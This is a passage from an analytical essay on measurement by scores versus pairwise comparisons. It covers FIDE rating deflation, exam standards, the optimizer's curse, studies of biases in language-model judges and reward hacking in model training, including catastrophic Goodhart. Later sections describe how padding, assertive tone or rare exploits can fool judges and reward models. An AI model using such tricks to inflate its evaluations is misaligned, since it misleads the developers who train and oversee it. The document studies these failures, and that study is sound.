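Between 2010 and 2013 this did little damage, because other newcomers started too high and lost points to the pool at about the same rate. That balance later disappeared, when starting ratings between 1000 and 1199 became the most common. The pool grew enormously, but the number of players rated 2200 or more stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010. Sonas doubts that so few of the new players reached master level, and thinks deflation held their ratings down.

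The ratings had also spread too far apart. Against opponents rated near 1400, players rated near 1000 performed like 1144s and players rated near 2000 performed like 1731s, so a rating gap of 1,000 points corresponded to a performance gap of less than 600. This error was visible in comparisons between players, because higher-rated players won less often than the formula predicted. But comparisons couldn't show whether a 2200-rated player in 2023 was as good as one in 2010, so Sonas had to base his argument about that on how the rating list had grown.

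On 1 March 2024, FIDE gave every player rated below 2000 a one-time increase of 0.4 × (2000 − rating), so a 1000-rated player moved to 1400 and a 1500-rated player to 1700. This changed the gaps between players' ratings but not their order. It also raised the lowest possible rating from 1000 to 1400 to stop newcomers from starting so low.

FIDE also changed the formula for first ratings by adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. A newcomer who scores one point in five games against 1500-rated players now starts at about 1425, rather than the 1260 or so that the five games alone would give. Sonas had suggested a similar change more than a decade earlier, with opponents rated 1600, but FIDE's officials rejected it, partly because the number seemed arbitrary. This time he chose 1800 by simulating how ratings would have developed under different choices.

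The imaginary opponents pull first ratings towards a fixed number, but they don't tie that number to a fixed standard of play, so an 1800 rating still means whatever 1800-rated players can currently do. The new formula also can't align the ratings of groups that seldom play each other. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players* quotes Otto Milvang, a critic of the plan, who pointed to a large difference between the ratings of Indian and German players and said nobody could tell whether it was real. If it isn't, a tournament that invites players by rating will invite the wrong ones. Public leaderboards that rate language models from pairwise votes raise similar questions about what a rating means over time.

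FIDE also restored a rule that treats any rating gap above 400 points as a gap of 400. Under this rule the favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%, so even a grandmaster with a K of 10 gains at least 0.8 points for beating a much weaker player. Sonas supported the change because most favourites with such large leads were scoring 92% or less, but the very best players can score higher. According to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the top players in the world, gained nine points in September 2025 from 11 wins in two American tournaments against opponents rated as low as 1800. FIDE withdrew the rule for players rated 2650 and above from 1 October. Whatever Nakamura's reasons for playing, his gains show that a player can raise a relative measure by choosing much weaker opponents, without getting better at chess.

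### Anchoring comparisons

Supporters of comparisons can answer much of this by keeping some references fixed. An exam board could mix essays from an earlier year into each new pool, including one that examiners judged just good enough to pass. If the board sets that essay's Bradley-Terry score at zero, a new essay that beats it 88% of the time has a score of 2, and a new essay that usually loses to it is probably not good enough. If pupils' writing gets worse nationwide, the new essays will beat the old ones less often. A chess program that never changed could serve as a fixed reference for chess ratings, and some methods of training language models use a fixed reference answer.

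Comparisons against a fixed reference become less informative as the items improve. A lead of 5 points means winning 99.3% of comparisons and a lead of 6 points means winning 99.8%, so telling them apart takes a very large number of comparisons. The board can add a stronger reference, but it then has to measure the distance between the old and new references, and any error in that measurement carries over into every later score.

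The judges also have to treat old and new items alike. England's examiners were already comparing new work with old when grades crept up. As Newton describes it, a committee that expects a boundary of about 120 marks might look at papers with 118 to 122 marks and find those most like the boundary papers from previous years. If it gives pupils the benefit of the doubt and settles on 119, slightly weaker papers can become the reference for the next committee. Keeping the original papers as the reference would stop errors from building up in this way, but it would not help if examiners came to prefer a style that pupils had learned to imitate.

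Absolute scores can drift in the same way. In one of Newton's examples, an exam is four marks easier than the previous year's, so the boundary for an E has to rise from 60 to 64 to keep the same meaning. A pupil with 62 marks would have passed in the first year and failed in the second. Because the questions changed, the same mark doesn't represent the same standard in both years.

Keeping the questions the same is not enough either, since the markers can change. In 2026 Burge and Benson's team stopped using two English questions to link that year's reference test to earlier ones. News events may have influenced pupils' answers to one of them, and the markers had applied a different standard to the other. The team spotted both because pupils' results on them had shifted relative to the other questions. If the markers had become more generous on every question, this check would have missed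 it. To detect such a change, the team could give the new markers some answers from an earlier year and see whether the marks matched the original ones.

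## The case that the format makes no difference

If examiners prefer a style that pupils have learned to imitate, they will give essays in that style higher marks and also pick them over others in comparisons. On this view, the choice between scores and comparisons matters little, because examiners apply the same flawed standard in both.

### The comparative AGI

The clearest statement of this position comes from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Gordon Seidoh Worley (2019), in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, had argued there that most proposals for giving AI systems human values would fail once the systems optimized hard enough. He blamed Goodhart's law combined with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than estimated.

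One commenter accepted the part about Goodhart's law but couldn't see why the optimizer's curse mattered, since an AI may overestimate how good its choice will be and still have chosen the best option available. The commenter wouldn't mind getting a utopia from an AI that had expected something even better.

The commenter illustrated this with an imagined "comparative AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that can do most things people can do.) The system takes a merit function, a rule for how good an outcome is, and predicts which of two choices is better by that rule. It can't determine whether both choices are wonderful or both awful. It sometimes gets a comparison wrong, but it never estimates how good a choice will be, so its choices can't fall short of an estimate.

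The commenter expected the comparative AGI to buy the same stocks and give the same advice as a normal AGI that scores every option with the same merit function. If that function wrongly valued stocks by how much they rose last year, the normal AGI would give its highest score to a stock at the top of a bubble, and the comparative AGI would prefer that stock to every other. Both owners would lose the same amount when the bubble burst. The only difference is that the normal AGI's owner would also have had a forecast that proved much too high. The commenter would therefore worry about Goodhart's law with either system "to the exact same extent and for the exact same reason".

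Worley conceded that Goodhart's curse technically requires a measure, but he was fairly sure that something like it would still occur with only an ordering. He knew of no formal proof and thought nobody had tried to find one. The two positions are compatible because the commenter was talking mostly about disappointment, which requires an estimate, while a bad choice can result from an ordering alone.

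### The optimizer's curse in numbers

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies people who estimate the value of each option and then pick the highest. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one will tend to be too high, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked.

Their simplest example has three options, each worth 0. The estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. But choosing that option does no harm, since the other two are also worth 0.

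Smith and Winkler then moved the true values apart in equal steps. The overstatements below come from their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because an error in the original simulation made most of these figures too low. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average overstatement of the option picked | Average shortfall from the best option |
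|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The overstatement is largest when all the options are equally good, and then it doesn't matter which one is selected. As the options move apart, the overstatement shrinks steadily, but the shortfall, which is how much worse the selected option is than the best one, first grows and then shrinks. A large overstatement therefore doesn't reliably indicate a large shortfall.

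The same thing happens with more options. Suppose there are 100, and each has a true value drawn from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is the true value plus an independent error drawn from the same curve. The best of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.51, so that is the best true value available. The proxy varies more, because it adds two independent quantities, and its standard deviation is √2. The averages are then:

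Top proxy score: 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55

True value of the option with that score: 3.55 / 2 ≈ 1.77

Best true value available: 2.51

Dividing the score by 2 removes the half that is, on average, luck. The score overstates the chosen option's value by about 1.77, and that option is about 0.73 worse than the best one.

Now suppose a judge with the same proxy only makes comparisons. A knockout tournament takes 99 comparisons, and the option with the highest proxy value wins all of its own, so the judge picks the same option as before. Nobody records the overstated score of 3.55, but the option is still worth 1.77 on average, and the shortfall of 0.73 remains.

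The chosen option is also still overestimated when options are ranked, although there is no score to show by how much. According to LessWrong's reference page *Goodhart's Curse*, an agent optimizing a proxy will implicitly seek out cases where the proxy exceeds the true value. Ranking favors these cases as much as scoring does, because an error of +2 moves an option up the order whether or not anyone knows the size of the error.

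A short argument supplies much of the proof that Worley thought was missing. If a ranking puts the wrong option first, that option's true rank must be lower, because no rank is above first. So the top-ranked option's average true rank is worse than first whenever such mistakes are possible. In the example with 100 options, it is about eighth on average.

A win rate can therefore also reintroduce the overstatement. If the judge compared the chosen option with each of the 99 others, the chosen option would win every time, for a win rate of 100%. A judge who could see the true values would give it a win rate of about 93%.

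Other researchers have studied selection by order in detail under the name *ordinal optimisation*, which ranks options by noisy observations of their hidden true values and selects the top few. *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (2019) analyses the probability that at least one of the selected options is among the best, for example in the top 10% of the population that the options come from. With the 100 options above, this probability is about 74% for the top-ranked option alone and about 98% for the top five together. A second check on a shortlist of five could therefore recover some of what the proxy loses. The shortlist is the same whether the judge scores the options or compares them.

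Worley also argued that errors would compound over repeated choices, until an optimizer might do worse than if it had never optimized. Another commenter in the same discussion replied that the optimizer's curse makes optimizers disappointed, but they still do better on average than people who don't optimize. The numbers support this reply. With 100 options, the top-ranked one has an average true value of 1.77, compared with 0 for a random option. Choosing from 10,000 options raises the top-ranked one's true value to about 2.72, even though the shortfall grows from 0.73 to 1.13.

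Comparisons also don't protect against the rare, huge errors that can make more selection harmful. If one harmful option in a thousand has an error of +50, a wide enough search will find it, and it will win whether options are compared with each other or scored separately.

### Why changing the scale changes nothing

Adding a constant to every score is only one of many changes that leave the comparisons as they were. Any change that preserves the order does the same. Let p(a) be the proxy value of option a, and let h be any function that gives a larger output for a larger input. Then

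p(a) > p(b) exactly when h(p(a)) > h(p(b))

So an option with the highest score before the change also has the highest score after it. In the example, raising e to the power of each score turns a top score of 3.55 into about 34.8, but the same option is still on top. Replacing the scores with ranks removes the distances between them entirely, but the same option still comes first.

*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) applies this fact to researchers who may submit only a limited number of papers. Suppose an author has ten manuscripts and may submit three. An author who overestimates the benefit from every manuscript but ranks the manuscripts correctly will submit the same three as a realistic author. Without the quota, the overestimates would matter, because the author would have to decide which manuscripts were worth submitting at all.

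The result holds whatever makes the proxy wrong, whether random noise, a bonus for padding or a merit function that leaves out something important. In each case the harm comes from how the proxy ranks the options, and changing the scale can't correct the ranking.

The argument does require a scale fine enough to distinguish the options. If a judge marks out of 7 and gives ten of the 100 options a 7, the scores leave a ten-way tie that comparisons could break. Nvidia's annotators, for example, often preferred one of two answers they had rated equally. But breaking ties helps only if the judge's finer preferences follow the objective, rather than, say, always favoring the longer answer.

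The commenter also claimed that the top-ranked choice is always the best one to take in expectation. That holds for the 100 options, whose errors all have the same spread, but not in general. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) gives a condition under which it is safe to choose from the top of a list. In its model, a firm receives a noisy ranking and knows which items are free and which are busy. If correcting the order of any wrongly ordered pair never makes a ranking less likely, the firm should always take either the first free item or the first busy item on the list.

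When the proxy is less accurate for some options than for others, the top-ranked option may not be the best choice. Suppose again that true values follow a standard bell curve. Option A has a proxy score of 4, but its error has a standard deviation of 2, so its expected true value is only 4 / (1 + 2²) = 0.8. Option B has a proxy score of 2, but its error has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so its expected true value is higher, at 2 / (1 + 0.5²) = 1.6.

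Smith and Winkler recommend making this correction with a Bayesian method, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. The method requires the scores and knowledge of how noisy each one is, so someone who has only been told that A beats B can't use it. This is an advantage of scores, but it comes from what people can do with them afterwards. If the comparative AGI made the correction before comparing the options, it would prefer B as well.

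### When the argument fails

The argument is sound if the judge ranks a fixed list of options by the same proxy in both formats and picks the top one. It can fail in four ways.

The judge may make different errors when comparing than when scoring. Suppose a plain essay deserves 8 marks and a padded one deserves 4. A judge who adds three marks for padding will score them 8 and 7, and the plain essay wins. If padding impresses the judge more when the essays are side by side, and effectively adds five marks, the padded essay wins by 9 to 8. Comparison could also reduce the error, if seeing a plain essay next to a padded one makes the padding easier to recognize. The commenter ruled out both possibilities by giving the two AGIs the same merit function, but people and language models may not rely on the same fixed score in both formats.

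The optimizer may maximize an average instead of picking a single option. Suppose a safe plan always yields 4, while a gamble yields 0 or 9 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average, 4.5. Taking the square root of every result preserves their order, but the safe plan now averages 2 and the gamble 1.5. *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty* (Han, 2009) explains that an average depends on the distances between values, which an order-preserving change of scale can alter. This matters for language models because training usually maximizes their average reward.

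The comparisons may be intransitive, in which case there may be no top option for the two formats to share. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, whichever option sits out the first comparison wins a knockout tournament, so anyone who controls the schedule can choose the winner.

Finally, the reference may change. Suppose a model with a Bradley-Terry score of 2 plays a reference with a score of 0 and wins 88% of the time. Later, a model with a score of 3 plays an improved reference with a score of 2 and wins 73% of the time. Anyone who keeps the model with the higher win rate will keep the worse one, but with accurate scores on a fixed scale they would have kept the better one. Those being compared can also change the reference, as workers did when they sabotaged their colleagues under a forced distribution.

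None of these failures consistently favors one format, and establishing how common or how large they are requires evidence as well as logic.

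## Whether a judge's biases grow when two answers are shown together

The choice between scoring answers one at a time and comparing them matters unless the judge applies the same standard in both formats. Researchers have tested this with language models as judges, keeping the answers fixed and changing only the format.

### Rewriting answers to sound better

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to make them more appealing without making them better, and checked whether the judges' verdicts changed. The rewrites were assertive (more confident), prolix (denser and more elaborate) or sycophantic (more polite and flattering). In one conversation, the original answer gives 15 as the number of people who boarded a bus, but the correct number is 38. The model was told to change only the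 tone, so its assertive version keeps the mistake and begins "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus".

The judges were two small and two large open-weight models. When scoring, a judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the seven possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. When comparing, the judge saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie.

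The first dataset was MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six language models. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when judges compared the two answers, and in about 9% when they scored them. The style of the rewrite made little difference to the comparisons, with an average win rate between 34.9% and 35.5% for all three styles.

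MT-Bench has no answer key for most of its questions, so a flipped verdict could be a correction. The researchers therefore built a second dataset of 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. A simple program can check whether an answer follows these instructions, and the judges had to assess only how well it did so. The researchers took answers that followed all three instructions and rewrote them in each style without breaking any. Both versions met the criterion equally well, so the right verdict was a tie.

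| Judge | Flipped verdicts, scores | Flipped verdicts, comparisons | Ties between equal answers, scores | Ties between equal answers, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

When two answers are equally good, picking the more assertive one does no harm in itself, but it inflates the win rate of any model that writes assertively.

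To test whether comparisons also lead to worse choices, the team paired answers that followed all three instructions with answers that broke one, two or all three. The two large judges usually ranked the compliant answer higher, whether they scored or compared the answers, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. The team then made the worse answer more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, mainly when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of scores hardly changed.

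### Whether a coarse scale explains the result

Stable scores don't show that a judge is useful, because a judge that gave every answer a 6 would be stable too. The scores may have stayed stable after the rewriting only because a seven-point scale is too coarse to reflect a change of tone.

Suppose a judge's impression of a plain answer is 5.2 and its impression of an assertive version of the same answer is 5.4. If scores are rounded to whole marks, both get a 5, but in a direct comparison the assertive version wins. The bonus for tone is 0.2 in both formats, and rounding hides it in the scores. Rounding would also hide a real improvement of 0.2.

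The scale's upper limit may have had the same effect. The answers in the test of equal pairs followed every instruction, so they probably got marks close to 7, which left little room for a bonus.

Tripathi and colleagues report identical scores for almost nine in ten pairs without explaining why. Averages over seven possible marks should be fractions such as 5.37, so two of them should rarely be identical. The researchers may have rounded the scores, or the judges may have been almost certain of the same mark for both answers in a pair.

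The test with unequal answers partly rules out this explanation. If the scale had been too coarse to separate the answers, the compliant one would not have scored higher. Rounding can turn a difference into a tie, but it can't reverse one. If a judge gives the compliant answer a 6 and the assertive one a 5, its unrounded impression of the compliant answer must also be higher, and a comparison based on the same impressions would pick that answer. Since the scores stayed accurate while the comparisons got much worse, the judge must have scored the compliant answer higher but picked the other one in many pairs. Random errors could explain a few of these reversals, but not a large drop in accuracy that appeared only after the tone changed, so tone must have counted for more when the judge saw both answers.

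However, this evidence is narrow because the test used one style, two judges and a criterion that a program can check. The paper also shows its results in a chart without exact figures. Answers of different quality differed by at least one broken instruction, so the test doesn't show whether seven marks are enough to separate answers that differ by less.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that absolute scores may be harder to manipulate than comparisons but still rank models wrongly. The researchers calculated Elo ratings for the six MT-Bench models from comparisons and from scores, then made the answers of the three lowest-rated models in each ranking more assertive. With comparisons, the bottom three were GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, and they rose considerably. With scores, the bottom three moved less. But the scores had wrongly put GPT-4 among them, below Alpaca-13B, a far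 weaker model.

All four judges date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of 2026. The team didn't use GPT models as judges because GPT models had written or rewritten the answers. The GPT models also strongly favored answers in a particular position and didn't provide the probabilities that the method required.

### Ordinary answers and misleading ones

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, did include GPT models, and found that the better format depends on the answers. They measured how often a judge agreed with people about which of two answers was better. They used 1,131 human verdicts on MT-Bench for ordinary answers and 319 pairs from the LLMBar dataset for misleading ones. In each LLMBar pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better. One instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The worse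 answer lists many uses of AI in medicine, finance and other fields, while the better one describes a single example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room.

| Judge | Ordinary answers, scores | Ordinary answers, comparisons | Misleading answers, scores | Misleading answers, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
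| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Every judge in the table was more accurate on ordinary answers when comparing them than when scoring them separately, but less accurate on misleading ones. Guessing would be right about half the time on the misleading pairs, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36.1% accuracy in comparisons means it systematically chose the worse answer. When it scored the answers separately, it did about as well as guessing.

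Coarse scores can't explain why comparisons did worse on the misleading pairs, because the scores there were probability-weighted averages, which can separate answers that would get the same whole mark. The MT-Bench scores were whole marks, which probably made scoring less accurate. But comparisons also did better on a third set of 358 ordinary pairs, where the scores were weighted. GPT-4 reached 95.8% by comparing and 88.6% by scoring, and GPT-4o reached 93.9% and 90.2%. Similarly, earlier work cited in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that model judges' comparisons correlate better with human preferences than their scores do.

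The disadvantage of comparisons on misleading answers shrank from 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge to 2 with GPT-4o. Better judges may therefore be less affected, at least by misleading answers of this kind. Answers written to fool a better judge might widen the gap again.

Jeong and colleagues also asked a judge to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. They read 100 of the explanations that had led to wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but had not given it enough weight.

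The paper's solution, PrePair, has the judge assess each answer in writing without seeing the other, then use both assessments to compare them. This raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68.0% to 78.1% with GPT-4o mini, but only from 85.9% to 86.2% with GPT-4o. The paper reports an average improvement of 24.48% across six judges, but this is an average of relative gains, in which a rise from 36% to 54% counts as 50%. The average gain is about 11 percentage points. On MT-Bench, PrePair did about as well as ordinary comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and about 3 points worse with the other two judges tested.

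In a control condition for PrePair, the judge wrote the same kind of assessment of each answer, but with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was then only 37.6%, so most of its gain from PrePair came from assessing the answers separately, and very little from writing more before the verdict. GPT-4o did equally well with both versions.

### Picking a winner when the scores barely differ

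The judges in both studies could have called more ties than they did. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examines what happens when a judge's own scores give little reason to prefer either answer. The study used 29 tasks, each with one answer from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale.

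The average scores of the two answers to a task differed by only 0.19 points with GPT-4o mini as judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1 mini. When comparing the answers directly, both judges still picked a winner on most tasks, though ties were allowed. On average, however, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons on a task went against its most common verdict, and on eight of the 29 tasks the figure was above 20% for each judge.

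Yagubyan concludes that comparing answers can turn weak or nonexistent preferences into verdicts that look decisive. The evidence supports this better for weak preferences than for nonexistent ones. Both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the scores had little room to differ. The study found no significant difference between the two models' scores, but the test pooled all 29 tasks. A judge that clearly preferred GPT-4o's answers on about half the tasks and GPT-4o mini's on the rest would also have produced that result.

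Scoring each answer 50 times also makes small gaps meaningful. A judge's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12 (0.6 × √(2/50)). A gap of 0.36 is three times that. GPT-4.1 mini therefore probably did have a slight preference on many of the tasks, which a single pair of scores would rarely have revealed. A comparison can reveal such a preference, but not how slight it is.

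### Stronger judges in 2026

Comparing two answers side by side can reveal a judge's slight preferences, which is useful when those preferences are right. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared the answers in each pair directly, only 3.9% tied.

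GPT-5's comparisons picked the answer favored by the reference labels in 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the labels did not. Comparisons were right in 66.3% of the pairs where the two answers were closest in quality and in 94.1% of those where they were furthest apart. Choosing answers by comparison achieved 61.2% of the improvement that perfect choices would have given over random ones, while choosing by score achieved 21.1%.

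In this case, a coarse scale hid real differences in quality. But the reference labels were also scores, stored with the dataset, so they are a proxy too. The answers had not been rewritten to appeal to the judge, so the test is closer to Jeong and colleagues' ordinary pairs than to their misleading ones.

Comparisons lost their advantage when Landesberg had GPT-5 choose the best of four answers by comparing every possible pair. Comparisons achieved 68.6% of the possible improvement and scores achieved 79.8%, even though comparing used about twice as much text. With GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 12.3% and 26.2%. These tests covered only 40 and 100 prompts, so they are weak evidence that scores are better, but they show that even a strong judge doesn't always do better by comparing.

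Recordings of speech allow a cleaner test of irrelevant differences, because researchers can make a recording louder without changing a word. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six models that judge speech quality, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five models that could make comparisons all tended to prefer a recording that was 6 decibels louder, picking it between 54% and 62% of the time, counting ties as half.

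This preference mostly didn't show up in the scores. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the louder and quieter versions identical scores but picked the louder one 59% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro favored louder versions most strongly in comparisons, yet it scored them slightly lower on average, though that difference could be due to chance.

The judges also preferred wordier sentences with the same meaning. For example, the plain version of one sentence begins "Perth is used for other settlements", while the wordier one says that "the name Perth has hence been used" for them. On average, the five judges picked the wordier version 71% of the time. Adding silence to make the plain recording equally long didn't remove the preference, so the judges were not simply rewarding longer recordings. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length and position only lowered its preference for the wordier version from 70.1%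 to 69.5%.

Huo and colleagues had 15 people compare some of the same recordings. The listeners picked the louder version 61% of the time, about as often as the judges did, but picked the richer version only 55% of the time, which could be due to chance. None of them gave scores, so their verdicts can't show whether comparing also increases people's biases.

Comparing did not increase every bias. When the researchers added half a second of silence to both ends of a recording, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its score by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale but showed no clear preference when comparing the two versions. With a full second of silence at each end, a specialised judge called UniSRM gave 86% of the padded recordings the same score as the originals but almost always picked the original in a comparison. Testing only scores or only comparisons would have missed one of these biases.

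### Errors that only comparisons can make

Unlike scores, comparisons can be intransitive, meaning that a judge can prefer answer A to B and B to C but not A to C. Tripathi and colleagues measured how often this happens with two Llama 3 models, which were older than the judges in their main experiments. The rate was 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When the models judged only how well the answers followed instructions, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%.

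A judge's preference between two answers can also depend on which other answers it sees. The same team asked the judges to rank three answers at a time, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two had changed. When the replaced answer was last in the list, the order reversed in 7.1% of cases with the larger model and 10.5% with the smaller one. When it was first, the order reversed in 13.5% and 17.0% of cases. If a judge scores each answer separately, replacing one gives it no reason to score the other two differently.

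Order matters even with only two items. In the test with richer sentences, the judge SpeechJudge-GRM picked the second recording in 91.6% of the comparisons that had a winner. Huo and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. This cancels a constant preference for one position but not a preference for louder recordings, and it doubles the number of comparisons.

### Why visible differences count for more

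Showing two answers together cancels the errors they share and leaves the differences. These include differences in quality, but also in tone, length and loudness. A simple formula separates two ways in which a bias can then decide the verdict. Let q be an answer's quality and s the bonus that its style earns when the judge sees it alone. The judge prefers A when

(q_A − q_B) + k × (s_A − s_B) > 0

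where k is how much more the bonus counts when both answers are in view. If k is 1, the bonus is the same in both formats.

When two answers are equally good, the first term is zero and the verdict depends only on style, however small the bonus is. This can happen even if k is 1. It is enough to explain why judges rarely called ties between equal answers, and why SQ-LLM picked louder recordings that it had scored no higher than the quieter ones.

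It doesn't explain the verdicts in which a judge scored the better answer higher and then picked the worse one. Those verdicts require a k above 1, as with the padded essay that gained three marks on its own but five beside a plain one. The experiments with assertive and misleading answers suggest that k was above 1 for those judges, though it was closer to 1 for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Jeong and colleagues suggest a reason by analogy with an interviewer, who may favor the more fluent of two engineers even if the other has better technical skills. They cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people facing complex choices relied on a few features of the options. A judge shown two answers can look for what sets them apart instead of checking each against the instruction, which is almost all a judge has to go on when it sees only one. This is still a hypothesis about language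 models, but it would explain why PrePair worked much better when the judge assessed the answers separately.

Comparing can also make real differences easier to see, which is probably why it did better on ordinary answers. The formula shows when that advantage disappears. If two answers differ by 0.5 in quality and the worse one has a style bonus of 0.2, a comparison picks the better answer as long as k is below 2.5. If the bonus grows to 0.6, the comparison picks the worse answer even when k is 1. Whole-number scores will often tie in both cases, which hides the real improvement in the first but avoids some of the harm in the second.

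The best format for judging ordinary answers may therefore stop being the best once a model is trained on the verdicts. Training could increase the style bonus until ordinary answers become misleading ones. These experiments couldn't show whether that happens, because the answers didn't change in response to the judges' preferences.

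## Training a model against scores and against win rates

Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model, and a judge scores their answers. Model A's answers always score 6 and are worth 6. Model B has learned an exploit that works one time in ten, producing an answer that scores 30 but is worth nothing. Its other answers score 5 and are worth 5. Model C's answers always score 6.1 because of a trick such as padding, but they are worth only 2.

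| Model | Average score | Win rate against A | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 50% | 6.0 |
| B | 7.5 | 10% | 4.5 |
| C | 6.1 | 100% | 2.0 |

Selecting by average score picks B, because one in ten of its answers pulls up the average. B's win rate is 10%, and it would still be 10% if the exploit scored 3,000. Selecting by win rate picks C, which is even worse. The trick adds 0.1 to C's average score, which is enough for C to win every comparison.

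Both measures rank C above A, so training against scores still rewards the trick, but much less than it rewards real progress. If A learned to write answers that are really worth 7, its average score would rise ten times as much as it would from the trick. Its win rate against the old version would rise to 100% in both cases.

These figures are based on a judge who always notices a difference of 0.1 and an exploit that stays rare. If further training made the exploit work every time, B would score 30 on average and beat A in every comparison.

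### Rare, very large errors

Developers usually try to limit errors like B's by penalizing a model for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance as a KL divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives every answer with the same probability as the starting model. If the starting model gave an answer one time in 1,000 and the trained model always gives it, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

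Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward have a heavy tail. A tail is heavy when the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose a model gives answers with errors above some size t more often, just often enough to raise its average reward by about 10. For errors above 1,000, it needs them in 1% of its answers. For errors above 1,000,000, it needs them in only 0.001%. The KL divergence depends on how rare those errors were to begin with:

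| Size of the errors | How often the model needs them | KL divergence if their chance was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if their chance was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, larger errors are so improbable that the penalty for using them never falls, but with the heavy tail, a model can use larger and rarer errors with almost no penalty. Its average reward goes up by 10 while 99.999% of its answers stay the same, so its real quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also proved that quality keeps rising as developers weaken the penalty if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

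A bounded reward prevents this failure. Since a win rate can't exceed 1, an answer that a model gives 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the model's average win rate, however large the error in the answer's score.

The limit has to apply to each answer before averaging. According to Kwa and colleagues, if developers limited only the credit for a model's average reward, its best strategy would be to stay almost identical to the starting model and make a few enormous errors, because a higher average would add little credit.

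Limiting rewards also does harm when very large rewards are genuine. If developers cap a stock-trading program's reward, the program has no incentive to seek enormous gains or avoid enormous losses.

Reward models may not make heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues looked at the rewards that two open reward models gave to thousands of random and model-written texts. Most of the distributions resembled a bell curve, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for the texts that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would reward most. A language model that used the best text they found in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and both reward models are small. Still, the evidence suggests that errors like B's are not the main problem with learned reward models. Win rates may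 therefore protect against a failure that is uncommon in this kind of training, although Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

### Overoptimization with and without scores

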